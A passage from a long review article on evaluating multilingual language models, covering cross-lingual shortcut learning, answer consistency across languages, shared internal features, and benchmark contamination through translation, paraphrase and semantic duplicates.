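| Paraphrase (PAWS-X) | 81.4 → 69.2 | 85.7 → 69.2 | 86.2 → 78.0 |
| Question answering (XQuAD) | 64.4 → 44.2 | 72.0 → 36.8 | 73.8 → 64.5 |

(Accuracy in per cent for the first two tasks, F1 for question answering.)

mBERT's entire loss on XNLI came from the entailment items, where accuracy fell from 61.3% to 22.3%. Its accuracy on the other two labels combined rose slightly, from 67.3% to 70.5%. Rajaee and Monz attributed this to reliance on word overlap, which also leads a model to expect a label other than entailment when the sentences share few words. They concluded that the models had mostly transferred dataset artifacts and biases from English to other languages, not linguistic knowledge.

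One objection is that the models had never seen a mixed item during training. Rajaee and Monz therefore tuned mBERT on mixed pairs. This improved accuracy on 28 of the 30 language pairings, but in 25 of them it lowered accuracy when the two languages were swapped. With Spanish premises and German hypotheses, for example, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 76.4%, but with German premises and Spanish hypotheses it fell from 65.3% to 43.1%. The swap should hardly have affected a model that had learned to connect the two languages.

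### What the shuffled words show

In a control experiment, Rajaee and Monz shuffled the words within every training sentence, fine-tuned mBERT on the shuffled text, and tested it on normal sentences. For question answering, they shuffled only the questions.

| Task, one language per item | Normal training | Shuffled training |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 65.7 | 63.8 |
| Paraphrase | 81.4 | 55.4 |
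| Question answering | 64.4 | 62.8 |

They described the scrambled data as meaningless and took the small drops in inference and question-answering scores as a sign that the benchmarks do not measure linguistic knowledge well. The experiment shows that mBERT could reach nearly its usual XNLI score without learning anything from the order of words in the training examples. XNLI evidently contains few items on which word order decides the answer.

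However, shuffling preserves much of the meaning. A scrambled pair still shows that one sentence mentions a dog and the other an animal, whether "never" occurs, and how many words the sentences share. A model can learn from the relation between "dog" and "animal" without relying on a shortcut. It had also learned a lot about word order from its earlier training on ordinary text, and it could use this on the normal test sentences. The control therefore doesn't show how much of the 63.8% came from shortcuts.

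The paraphrase task behaves differently because its makers built it from sentence pairs that share nearly all their words whether or not they mean the same thing, such as "The judge paid the actor" and "The actor paid the judge". Scrambling the word order removes most of the information that separates the two labels, and accuracy fell to roughly chance.

This result also counts against the claim that mostly artifacts had carried over. After normal training on English alone, mBERT scored 84.6% on the German paraphrase items and 77.0% on the Chinese ones. It can't have done this by counting shared words, so something it learned about word order in English must also have worked in German and Chinese. It may still have learned something shallow, such as checking whether the sentences share pairs of neighbouring words, a possibility Rajaee and Monz raise themselves.

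### Shortcuts or weak alignment

Poor alignment between languages, rather than a shortcut, could explain the drop on mixed items. A multilingual model is well aligned if it represents a sentence and its translation in much the same way. A poorly aligned model may process Arabic and Spanish adequately but fail to detect that an Arabic premise supports a Spanish hypothesis. It would then treat the sentences as unrelated and answer "neutral", losing accuracy on entailment items without using any shortcut.

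Separate scores for neutral and contradiction would help here. Weak alignment should also lower accuracy on contradictions, because the model would call them neutral. Rajaee and Monz combined the two labels, so a rise in accuracy on one could hide a fall on the other.

The best evidence for weak alignment comes from comparing InfoXLM with XLM-R. Both learned the inference task from the same English examples, so the same shortcuts were available to both, and they did about equally well when each item was in one language (75.4% and 74.2%). When items mixed languages, InfoXLM lost 5.1 points and XLM-R lost 9.4. In question answering, InfoXLM lost 9.3 points and XLM-R lost 35.2. The obvious reason for the difference is that InfoXLM was trained on translated sentence pairs. The paraphrase task also suggests weak alignment. Word overlap does not predict the label in that task, yet mBERT's accuracy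 on true paraphrases fell from 81.4% to 45.7% when the sentences were in different languages.

Weak alignment does not explain mBERT's results in Swahili, one of its worst languages. When both sentences were in Swahili, it got 68.1% of the entailment items right, more than in German, but only 41.4% of the neutral and contradiction items. When only one sentence was in Swahili, it got 8.3% and 64.2% right. A model that handles a language poorly but predicts "entailment" when the two sentences share words would produce this pattern. The match isn't perfect, because some of the errors on the other labels were probably confusions between neutral and contradiction. Still, both explanations seem partly right, and mBERT seems to have relied more on word overlap in the languages it handled worst.

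The two explanations are also harder to separate than they seem. In a model that is well aligned across languages, "dog" and "perro" have similar representations, so the overlap shortcut can match words between languages. Better alignment would then improve scores on mixed items whether the model uses that shortcut or understands the sentences.

Tests of newer models are also inconclusive. *Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on inference items generated from logical templates and translated into five languages. It found that mixing languages did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it. But most of the models scored about 30% to 40%, and chance is 33%, so they had little accuracy to lose. Gemma 7B rose from 17.0% on English pairs to 32.9% with English premises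 and Hindi hypotheses, which only brought it up to chance. Fanar 9B, the only clearly competent model, scored 65.1% in English, 67.0% with German premises and French hypotheses, and 44.6% with English premises and Hindi hypotheses.

Han and colleagues mixed languages within English test items by randomly replacing the instructions, question or options with translations. Small models often scored higher on these items than their average across single languages, because the mixtures contained some English. Larger models tended to score below their average, so doing well in many languages separately evidently doesn't guarantee doing well when they are mixed.

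### The same answer in every language

If a model's answers depend on the words of one language, they should change when the language does. Researchers can check this without knowing the right answers. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, defined consistency as

C = (1/n) Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ*)

where rᵢ is the model's response to item i, rᵢ* is its response to another version of the item, and f is 1 if the two responses mean the same and 0 otherwise. They had GPT-3.5 translate the questions itself, so that both versions meant the same by its own lights. A model that names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German is wrong but consistent. GPT-3.5 was often inconsistent, even about simple facts.

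Some 2026 models are far more consistent. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), eight models answered questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. A model can be consistent across languages by giving the same answer to every question. Grok was consistent on 83.3% of the votes, but this is less impressive than it looks because it voted "no" at least 83% of the time in every language. GPT-5.4 said "yes" to nearly half of the questions, so its consistency can't have come from a fixed answer.

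When questions do have right answers, accuracy alone produces some agreement. Suppose a model is right with probability a in each of two languages, its errors are independent, and each item has k options. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options, then

expected agreement = a² + (1 − a)² / (k − 1)

For a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 0.64 + 0.013, or about 65%. The items the model gets wrong in both languages are the most informative, because by chance it should give the same wrong answer to only a third of them. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) sorts pairs of answers into both right, one right and both wrong to check whether a method improves consistency for reasons other than accuracy.

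A high rate of shared errors across languages would show that the answers have a common source, but that source could easily be a shortcut. A model that treats any negation as a sign of contradiction will make the same mistakes in English, Greek and Thai. Consistency is therefore good evidence against rules tied to the words of one language, but no evidence against rules based on meaning or item structure.

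For every pair of 61 languages, Han and colleagues measured how often a model chose the same option in both. On factual questions, agreement was strongest within language families, and answers in Croatian and Serbian were almost identical. They divided agreement by average accuracy to adjust for accuracy, but this overcorrects. A model that gives identical answers in two languages gets a ratio of 2 if it is right half the time and 1 if it is always right.

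Inconsistency between languages does not prove a shortcut either, because models often give different answers to the same question within a single language. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) reports 32 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B to each maths problem in each language. The answers agreed more within a language than between languages, so only the difference between the two rates of agreement is due to the language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) also uses repeated answers, in this case to open-ended questions, and reports systematic differences between languages in four models, including Llama 4 Maverick. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), which covers 30 models and six languages, reports that several models with more than 20 billion parameters are still noticeably inconsistent.

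A model may also have learned a fact mainly from texts in one language. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models which country various people, cities and festivals belong to. Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4% of the time when asked in the country's own language, and 9.9% of the time in other languages. For Llama 3 8B, the error rates were 4.6% and 25.8%.

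They took this as evidence that models store facts separately for each language. But their benchmark also has a shortcut. A model that always names a country where the question's language is spoken would be right every time in the first condition and wrong every time in the second. If models do this when they are unsure, part of the gap comes from guessing. A simple check would be to count how often wrong answers to Arabic questions are "Saudi Arabia".

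The right answer to some questions may differ from one language to another. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks usually copy the answers from one language to all the others without asking doctors in other countries, and that researchers have assumed, but not shown, that advice should be the same everywhere.

### Features that languages share

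Studies of models' internal workings help explain why both abilities and shortcuts carry over between languages. Researchers train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break a model's internal activity into "features", each of which ideally responds to one thing, such as negation or French text. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports 540 language-specific features among two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Features that respond to nine or more languages occur mostly in the early and middle layers.

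A more recent tool, the cross-layer transcoder, follows features from layer to layer. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses transcoders trained on equal amounts of several languages, to avoid biasing the features towards the dominant ones. According to the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), such work has found three phases of processing, in which features in the middle layers respond to many languages about equally and those nearer the beginning and end are more tied to particular languages. The overview concludes that the shared features in the middle layers are a basic property of language models, not merely a result of training mostly on English.

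Suppose that "never", "jamais" and "nunca" all activate one negation feature. If training on English items strengthens the link between that feature and the answer "contradiction", the link will also work in French and Spanish. A correct understanding of how negation changes a sentence could carry over the same way. A rule that works in a new language therefore depends on shared features, but it may still be the wrong rule. To find out which rule a model has learned, a researcher needs items in which a negated hypothesis is entailed, and those can be in any language, including English.

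### Tests of features that English lacks

A translated test can only contain what its makers could express in English. Hlavnova and Ruder (2023), in *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features*, instead wrote templates for questions in 12 languages and generated 2,000 items from each. Most of the templates cover things that every language expresses, such as negation and numbers, but some test features that are particular to one language:

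- Swahili counts the hours from sunrise and sunset, so 11:30 a.m. is 5:30 in the morning.
- Finnish marks possession with endings. *Koulu* is "school" and *kouluni* is "my school".
- Chinese uses over 150 measure words, which depend on the kind of object being counted.
- Russian has different verbs for a single journey and a habitual one.

The models were Google's, from 2023 and before. The table gives their accuracy without worked examples.

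| Feature | mT5-XXL | PaLM, largest version | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili time | 0 | 13.6 | 69 |
| Finnish possessives | 1.2 | 63.4 | 98.7 |
| Chinese measure words | 38.8 | 71.6 | 77.5 |
| Russian motion verbs | 62.6 | 90 | 99.4 |

The largest PaLM got 70.6% on the Swahili tests of ordinary features but only 13.6% on time, so general weakness in Swahili does not explain the low scores on time. The model may have used the English way of telling time, which would give an answer six hours off. If so, the test exposed a reliance on the English convention that a translated test could not, because that convention gives the right answer in English.

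Templates also have problems, since a model may fail on one particular construction. PaLM 2 averaged 88.7% on the ordinary Finnish tests but scored 0% on those that used comparatives in conditional sentences. Some errors have little to do with understanding. In the Slovak negation tests, about half of the largest PaLM's wrong answers were wrong only in the form of the word, such as a missing accent.

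Passing a test written originally in Swahili rules out more than passing a translated one, because the model can't have relied on cues from an English original. It might still have learned from Swahili text to shift clock times by six hours, but the test is meant to measure that ability.

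## Test items that leak through translation and paraphrase

A translated test may share hardly any words with its English original, but the questions are the same, and the model may have been trained on them. People publish, copy and discuss benchmarks online, and some of that text ends up in training data. If the test items are included, Premise 3, that they are new to the model, is false. Developers usually check for this contamination by searching the training data for strings of words from the test, but that search misses translations.

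### Studying the answers in Spanish

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deliberately leaked test items to two models. The items came from three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC Challenge (school science questions) and MathQA (math word problems). They used Llama 3 8B to translate the items into seven languages. Then they trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 1.5 7B on one benchmark in one language at a time, going through the items 36 times, and tested the models on the English originals. The table's column headings give the language of the leaked items.

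| Model and English test | No leak | English | Spanish | French | German | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 65.3 | 71.1 | 68.1 |
| Llama 3, MathQA | 42.0 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 95.1 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3, ARC | 60.8 | 91.6 | 73.3 | 74.9 | 61.2 | 56.2 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 1.5, MMLU | 60.1 | 97.9 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 67.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen 1.5, MathQA | 39.0 | 95.6 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
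| Qwen 1.5, ARC | 64.2 | 97.0 | 63.7 | 69.4 | 61.2 | 84.0 | 52.6 |

Leaked test items raised scores on MMLU and MathQA whatever language they were in. The gains were largest on MathQA, but they are weaker evidence of transfer between languages because most of its answer options are numbers, which look the same in any translation. Leaks in European languages usually raised scores more than leaks in Asian languages. The features that languages share inside a model presumably transfer memorised answers between languages as well as skills.

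The ARC results are erratic. Llama 3 fell from 60.8% to 46.2% after training on the Korean items, and training on the translated items lowered Qwen's score in five of the seven languages. Yao and colleagues suspected that poor translations were the cause. Training on garbled text 36 times over may also have damaged the models.

### Why the usual detectors missed it

Yao and colleagues tried three existing detectors on these models. The first compares the probability a model assigns to the test items in their published order and in a shuffled order, since a model that has memorised the file should assign a higher probability to the published order. The second hides one answer option and prompts the model to supply it. The third gives the model a question and checks whether it continues with the exact wording of the options.

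All three detectors look for memory of the English wording, which the models trained on translations had never acquired. On the third detector, Llama 3 matched 10.0% of the wording of the MMLU options before any leak, 73.3% after the English leak and 2.4% after the Spanish one. By this measure, the model trained on the Spanish test appeared less contaminated than the model that had seen no leak. The order-based detector flagged only one of the 42 translated leaks, with a p-value of 0.003, and chance alone would produce at least one value that low in 42 tests about one time in eight. It also missed four of the six English leaks.

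Their own test makes the questions easier by replacing the wrong options with right answers to other questions. For example, a question about the capital of France might offer Paris, photosynthesis, 1789 and the left ventricle. A model that understands the question should do better than before, but one that has only learned which answers are right somewhere in the benchmark will recognise all four options and so may not improve.

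Without a leak, Llama 3 rose from 63.8% on the original MMLU to 90.1% on the altered version. After the Spanish leak it fell from 80.6% to 62.8%, and after the French leak from 79.2% to 36.5%. On ARC, the model trained on Italian items fell from 79.9% to 26.4%, about the score expected from guessing among four options. These models seem to have learned a shortcut from the leak, picking an option they had memorized as correct.

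The test is less convincing where the original score is already high. On MathQA, Llama 3 gained 13.6 points without a leak and only 1.6 after the Spanish leak, which Yao and colleagues counted as a sign of contamination. But a model that starts at 94.0% can gain 6 points at most. It is fairer to compare the share of errors that each model eliminated:

share eliminated = (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

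This gives 23% for the clean model and 26% for the contaminated one, so by this measure the test did not detect the leak.

They also applied the test to 12 released models and flagged Microsoft's Phi-2 on MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points. But Phi-2 had scored 23.8% on the original questions, slightly below chance, so its score was not inflated. A small gain can also mean that the model is weak or that the evaluation went wrong.

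Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, repeated the experiment with Arabic. They trained four small models on ordinary English questions plus none, a tenth, half or all of the translated test items. Every model's English MMLU score rose steadily as the share of translated items increased. With the full set, Mistral 7B went from 57.7% to 69.0%, Llama 3.2 1B from 33.2% to 43.1%, Qwen3 1.7B from 55.3% to 58.1% and Gemma 3 1B from 22.0% to 28.4%. A detector based on unusually confident word predictions did worse than chance at identifying the leaked MMLU items.

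Adding Arabic items also meant more training overall, and Abbas and colleagues did not hold back any test items for comparison. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice at answering multiple-choice questions, especially for Gemma, which started below the 25% expected from guessing. On XQuAD, where the model can read the answer in a passage, the results were mixed. Mistral's score rose from 30.2 with no leaked items to 45.5 with a tenth of them leaked, then fell to 11.4 with all of them leaked.

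Abbas and colleagues proposed measuring how often a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. For Gemma, this rose from 27.4% to 85.1%. Gemma got only 28.4% of the English questions right, so most of that agreement was probably on wrong answers, as would happen if it had started to favour one letter. They accept that consistency can have causes other than a leak, and present it as a diagnostic rather than proof.

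### Translations recalled from memory

Machine translation benchmarks are even more exposed to leakage, because the same sentences may appear in hundreds of languages. The documented training data of Bloomz, an open multilingual model, included one such benchmark, FLORES-200. In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Bloomz on all pairs of 15 languages, with Llama 3.1 8B as a control.

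The translations were scored with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Even excellent translators seldom choose the same words as the reference, so a score of 80 is suspicious. Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 when translating into eight of the languages from most of the others. Llama reached 30 to 40 in only a few translation directions.

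Bloomz's translations from English into Tamil, Malayalam and Odia scored close to zero on two separately built collections of text, even though the scores above make it look like a strong translator into these languages.

Bloomz had evidently memorised the target sentences, and inputs worded quite differently from the originals could trigger them. Tan and colleagues replaced the original Vietnamese sentences with ones that Llama had translated into Vietnamese from the Portuguese versions. These had a BLEU overlap of only 30.8 with the originals, yet Bloomz still scored 79.4 when translating them into Tamil. Paraphrases of the original Vietnamese had a higher overlap (62.6) but led to a lower score (62.2).

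The names in a sentence may be part of what triggers a memorised translation. When Tan and colleagues replaced all the names, Bloomz's scores fell by 10 to 20 points and Llama's by about 10. Llama's scores fell because a correct translation of the new sentence no longer matches the old reference. Only the difference between the two models' drops can be evidence of memorisation, so this probe is weaker than it appears from Bloomz's drop alone.

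They also trained Llama on FLORES sentences paired with English. Its BLEU scores then rose by up to 16 points in most translation directions it had not been trained on, such as Tamil to Japanese, but a measure of similarity in meaning fell in most of them. One would expect this if the model recalled the reference translations only in part, because its output could overlap more with them while keeping less of their meaning.

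These experiments add the leaked data at the end of training, which may exaggerate its effect. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, instead trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 325 billion tokens (pieces of words). They first removed the test items that already had matches in the training data, about 10% of the total. Then they inserted translation pairs from WMT 2023, an annual translation competition, at various points in training. This raised the larger model's BLEU scores by up to 30 points, and its average inflation was 2.5 times the smaller model's.

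The inserted pairs were good translations, so the model might really have learned to translate better from them. To separate the two effects, Kocyigit and colleagues used the 2024 competition's test set, which had not leaked:

inflation = (gain on the leaked test) − (gain on the new test)

For the language pairs that both competitions covered, the average difference reached 26 points. The leak caused nearly all of the apparent improvement in those cases.

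Leaking only the source sentences or only their translations had little effect. This is compatible with Bloomz's memorised targets, because Bloomz was trained on each target sentence paired with versions in other languages. Leaks also had almost no effect in three languages that were virtually absent from the training data, including Wolof and Yoruba, so a model seems to need some ability in a language to benefit from a leak in it.

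The timing of the leak made a large difference. After an early leak of 100 copies, the German-to-English score peaked at about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. A leak spread evenly through training usually inflated the final score most. A stray copy of a test early in training probably matters much less than the results of Yao and colleagues suggest, but the same material scattered across the web could matter a great deal.

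### Different problems with the same solution

A test item can leak through a different problem with the same solution method, as well as through a copy or translation. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. A common textbook exercise asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, although the two share almost no wording.

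In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination. They searched for duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The search covered all of the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the earlier general text, about 260 gigabytes in total.

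They first turned every text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared each test item u with each training text v by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then checked up to 100 of the most similar texts from each part of the training data for duplicates, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs it flagged. Almost no pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8.

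Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. None were found for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, and few for ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. However, at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test items appeared word for word in the training data. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

The judge's errors matter because one false match is enough to count a test item as duplicated. On a hand-labelled sample, the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. With 100 independent candidates per task, that error rate alone would give 99% of tasks (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰) at least one false match before the second check. The MBPP result still holds, because about 40% of the closest texts were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce. The 76% figure for CodeForces is less certain, because only 28% of its problems had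 a duplicate as their closest match, so the figure depends on weaker matches further down the list.

Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. A typical filter removes training text that shares 13 consecutive words or word pieces with a test item. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the filters of several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and none removed more than 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

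Translation between human languages accounted for only 1.6% of the CodeForces duplicates and 1.0% of the MBPP ones in this data. The most common kind of duplicate was a different problem with the same algorithm (63% and 43%). These are programming tasks in a largely English corpus, so translated copies might be more common elsewhere.

Some developers now compare meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. The roughly 5 million possible pairs are manageable, but doing the same for trillions of words of general text would take far more computation.

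### Gains on items that nobody leaked

To measure how semantic duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 7B on duplicates of one half (the seen items) and tested it on the original items of both halves. As a control for each benchmark, they chose a different one meant to require similar skills. They used the detective puzzles of TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP, both of which are Python benchmarks.

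| Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, no extra training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Same facts, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| **ZebraLogic**, no extra training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| **MBPP**, no extra training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
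| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the leaked and the unseen half of the items, while the control stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, a gain that reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. Recall can't explain the gain on the unseen half, because the model had never seen copies of those mysteries. Checking items one by one and removing the leaked ones would not eliminate the gain, since half of the items that benefited had not leaked.

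The flat control score is weaker evidence than it looks. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. If those puzzles are far too hard for the model, it could have become much better at deduction without any change in its score. ARC Challenge is also a poor control, because it tests school science while ZebraLogic tests deduction. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

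Their most suitable control did not fit the pattern. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised HumanEval scores by 11.7 points, more than it raised MBPP scores. The model may have become better at short Python exercises in general, which would be a real but narrow improvement.

The MuSR result is also harder to interpret because Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than Olmo 3, wrote the worked solutions Olmo 3 was trained on. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote them, the score after training on exact copies was about 82% instead of 87%, so the score depended partly on the quality of the reasoning in the solutions. Separating skill specific to MuSR from better reasoning about mysteries would require training on mysteries from another source, with solutions written by the same model.

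The ZebraLogic results gave little support to the idea that paraphrased leaks matter. Paraphrases hardly changed the score, and combining three kinds of alteration lowered it to about 28%. The model had also been exposed to about half of the items before the experiment, so the half labeled "unseen" was not really unseen.

### A more realistic dose

A model trained only on duplicates sees far more of them than it would by accident, so Spiesberger and colleagues used MBPP to estimate how often duplicates occur naturally. Of the 0.1% of training texts most similar to a given task, about 40% were duplicates of it, which gives a rate of about 4 in 10,000 (0.001 × 0.4). They then trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, or on the same set with 500 replaced by duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

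| Model | Before training | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%, which is about where Olmo 3 started. Olmo 3's result is the least certain because the duplicates had made no difference on the unseen mysteries after five passes, and part of the later gap came from the model trained on ordinary data falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

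The Qwen models scored 99% to 100% on the seen items after training on exact copies, compared with 74% to 78% after training on semantic duplicates. The two kinds of leak had about the same effect on the unseen items. A filter that removes only exact copies would therefore have prevented the memorisation but left most of the gain on unseen items.

This much duplication is probably unrealistic for MuSR. Each seen mystery had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, but together the duplicates made up 5% of the data, and practice on all 500 presumably helped with the unseen mysteries. The rate comes from MBPP, whose beginners' programming exercises are common online, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR. One training text can also duplicate several MBPP tasks, so adding up the rates for single tasks overstates the total. But developers now often rephrase training data on purpose,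 and closed models' data may contain far more duplicates than Olmo 3's. The 10 to 11 points show the effect this much duplication can have, but not how much any particular model's score is inflated.

### Practice for the test

If copies of some test items in the training data raise a model's scores on other items just as much, they may be providing little more than ordinary practice. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) further trained GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, on either test items or an equal number of other items from the same dataset, then tuned it on the task. The two versions did about equally well on several summarisation and question-answering datasets.

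Palavalli and colleagues count the first as contamination and the second as legitimate preparation, since no test answers leak. Premise 3 nevertheless excludes both.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a broader kind of preparation, which they call training on the test task. Developers may add question-and-answer data to general training text, or choose their training data by how well it improves benchmark scores. Neither requires any test items. To estimate the effect, they fitted this equation to the scores of 56 models:

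A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c is the value of log C at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same computing power. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

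The researchers then trained every model on the same questions before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. After this training, the newer models' advantage disappeared. Models also moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K rankings and 4.8 in the MMLU rankings.

A further experiment suggests that leaked items were not the main cause. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers scored each answer by how probable the model found its text. The newer models had a large advantage when the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does. The questions were the same, so memory of the answers should have helped in both formats. On MMLU, the newer models' lead vanished when the researchers removed the lettered options. The newer models had become better at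 multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily know more.

This is skill at a test format, and an out-of-domain test in the same format would not expose it. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because people also learn maths by practising problems. The 19 points could be real skill that the newer models acquired earlier than the others.

A model can also do better on one test than another because it has had more practice with that kind of task, even if neither test has leaked. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA when tested directly, but much more similarly after each model had adapted to the task. A model that does well on one test and badly on the other may therefore be unfamiliar with the second task rather than relying on a shortcut in the first.

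Developers can also openly aim their training at benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a filter that removes passages sharing 8 to 13 consecutive words or word pieces with the paper's main benchmarks. A paraphrased test item would pass through this filter. The paper also uses a second group of benchmarks that don't overlap with the first, which is a better safeguard than the filter alone.

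### Choosing a second test

Kocyigit and colleagues could expose their leak because the 2024 test used new sentences. Translating the 2023 sentences into another language would have been a much weaker check, as the FLORES results show. XNLI has the same items in all 15 languages, so a leak of the English version could in principle affect the score in every language.

It is less clear how strongly an English leak spreads to other languages. Yao and colleagues also tested their Llama 3 models on MMLU in all of the languages. The model trained on the English test averaged only 52.0%, despite scoring 98% in English, while the one trained on the French version had the highest average. A translated test can therefore reveal a leak if memorized answers don't carry over well between languages, and a score of 98% in English with far lower scores elsewhere would be suspicious. Equally high scores in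 every language would be harder to interpret, since they could come from either skill or memorized answers that do carry over.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control from the same domain alongside every benchmark, and choosing one on which the model scores well above chance. Their results suggest that the control must also test the same ability as the benchmark, which ARC Challenge does not do for logic puzzles, and that researchers must search the training data for duplicates of the control too. If web text contains as many solutions to HumanEval's tasks as to MBPP's, good scores on both could come from exposure to those solutions.

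## New versions of familiar problems

A model that can solve a maths problem should also solve it with different names and numbers, while a model that has only memorised the answer should fail. Researchers have tested this mainly with GSM8K, whose school maths problems have been public since 2021. In one of them, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the question is how much she earns per day. With x eggs and a price of y dollars, this becomes a template with the answer

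(x − 7) × y, where x is greater than 7

Two instances of it could be:

| | Name | Eggs (x) | Price (y) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Janet | 16 | $2 | $18 |
| New instance | Amina | 31 | $4 | $96 |

The original problem and the new version need the same steps, but a model that had only memorised the answer "18" would get the new version wrong. Some tests also add an irrelevant sentence, such as "Janet's uncle brings her 41 apples every week."

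The new numbers have to be chosen carefully because they can make the arithmetic harder. With 143 eggs at $17 each, the structure is the same, but the last step is 136 × 17 instead of 9 × 2. A model could then do worse on the new version without having memorised anything.

### Problems written from scratch

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without templates or help from language models. To match GSM8K's difficulty, they showed each writer three GSM8K problems with a given number of calculation steps and asked for a new one with the same number. They then discarded problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. When 19 other people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they were right 21.8% of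 the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In a 15-minute test, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems.

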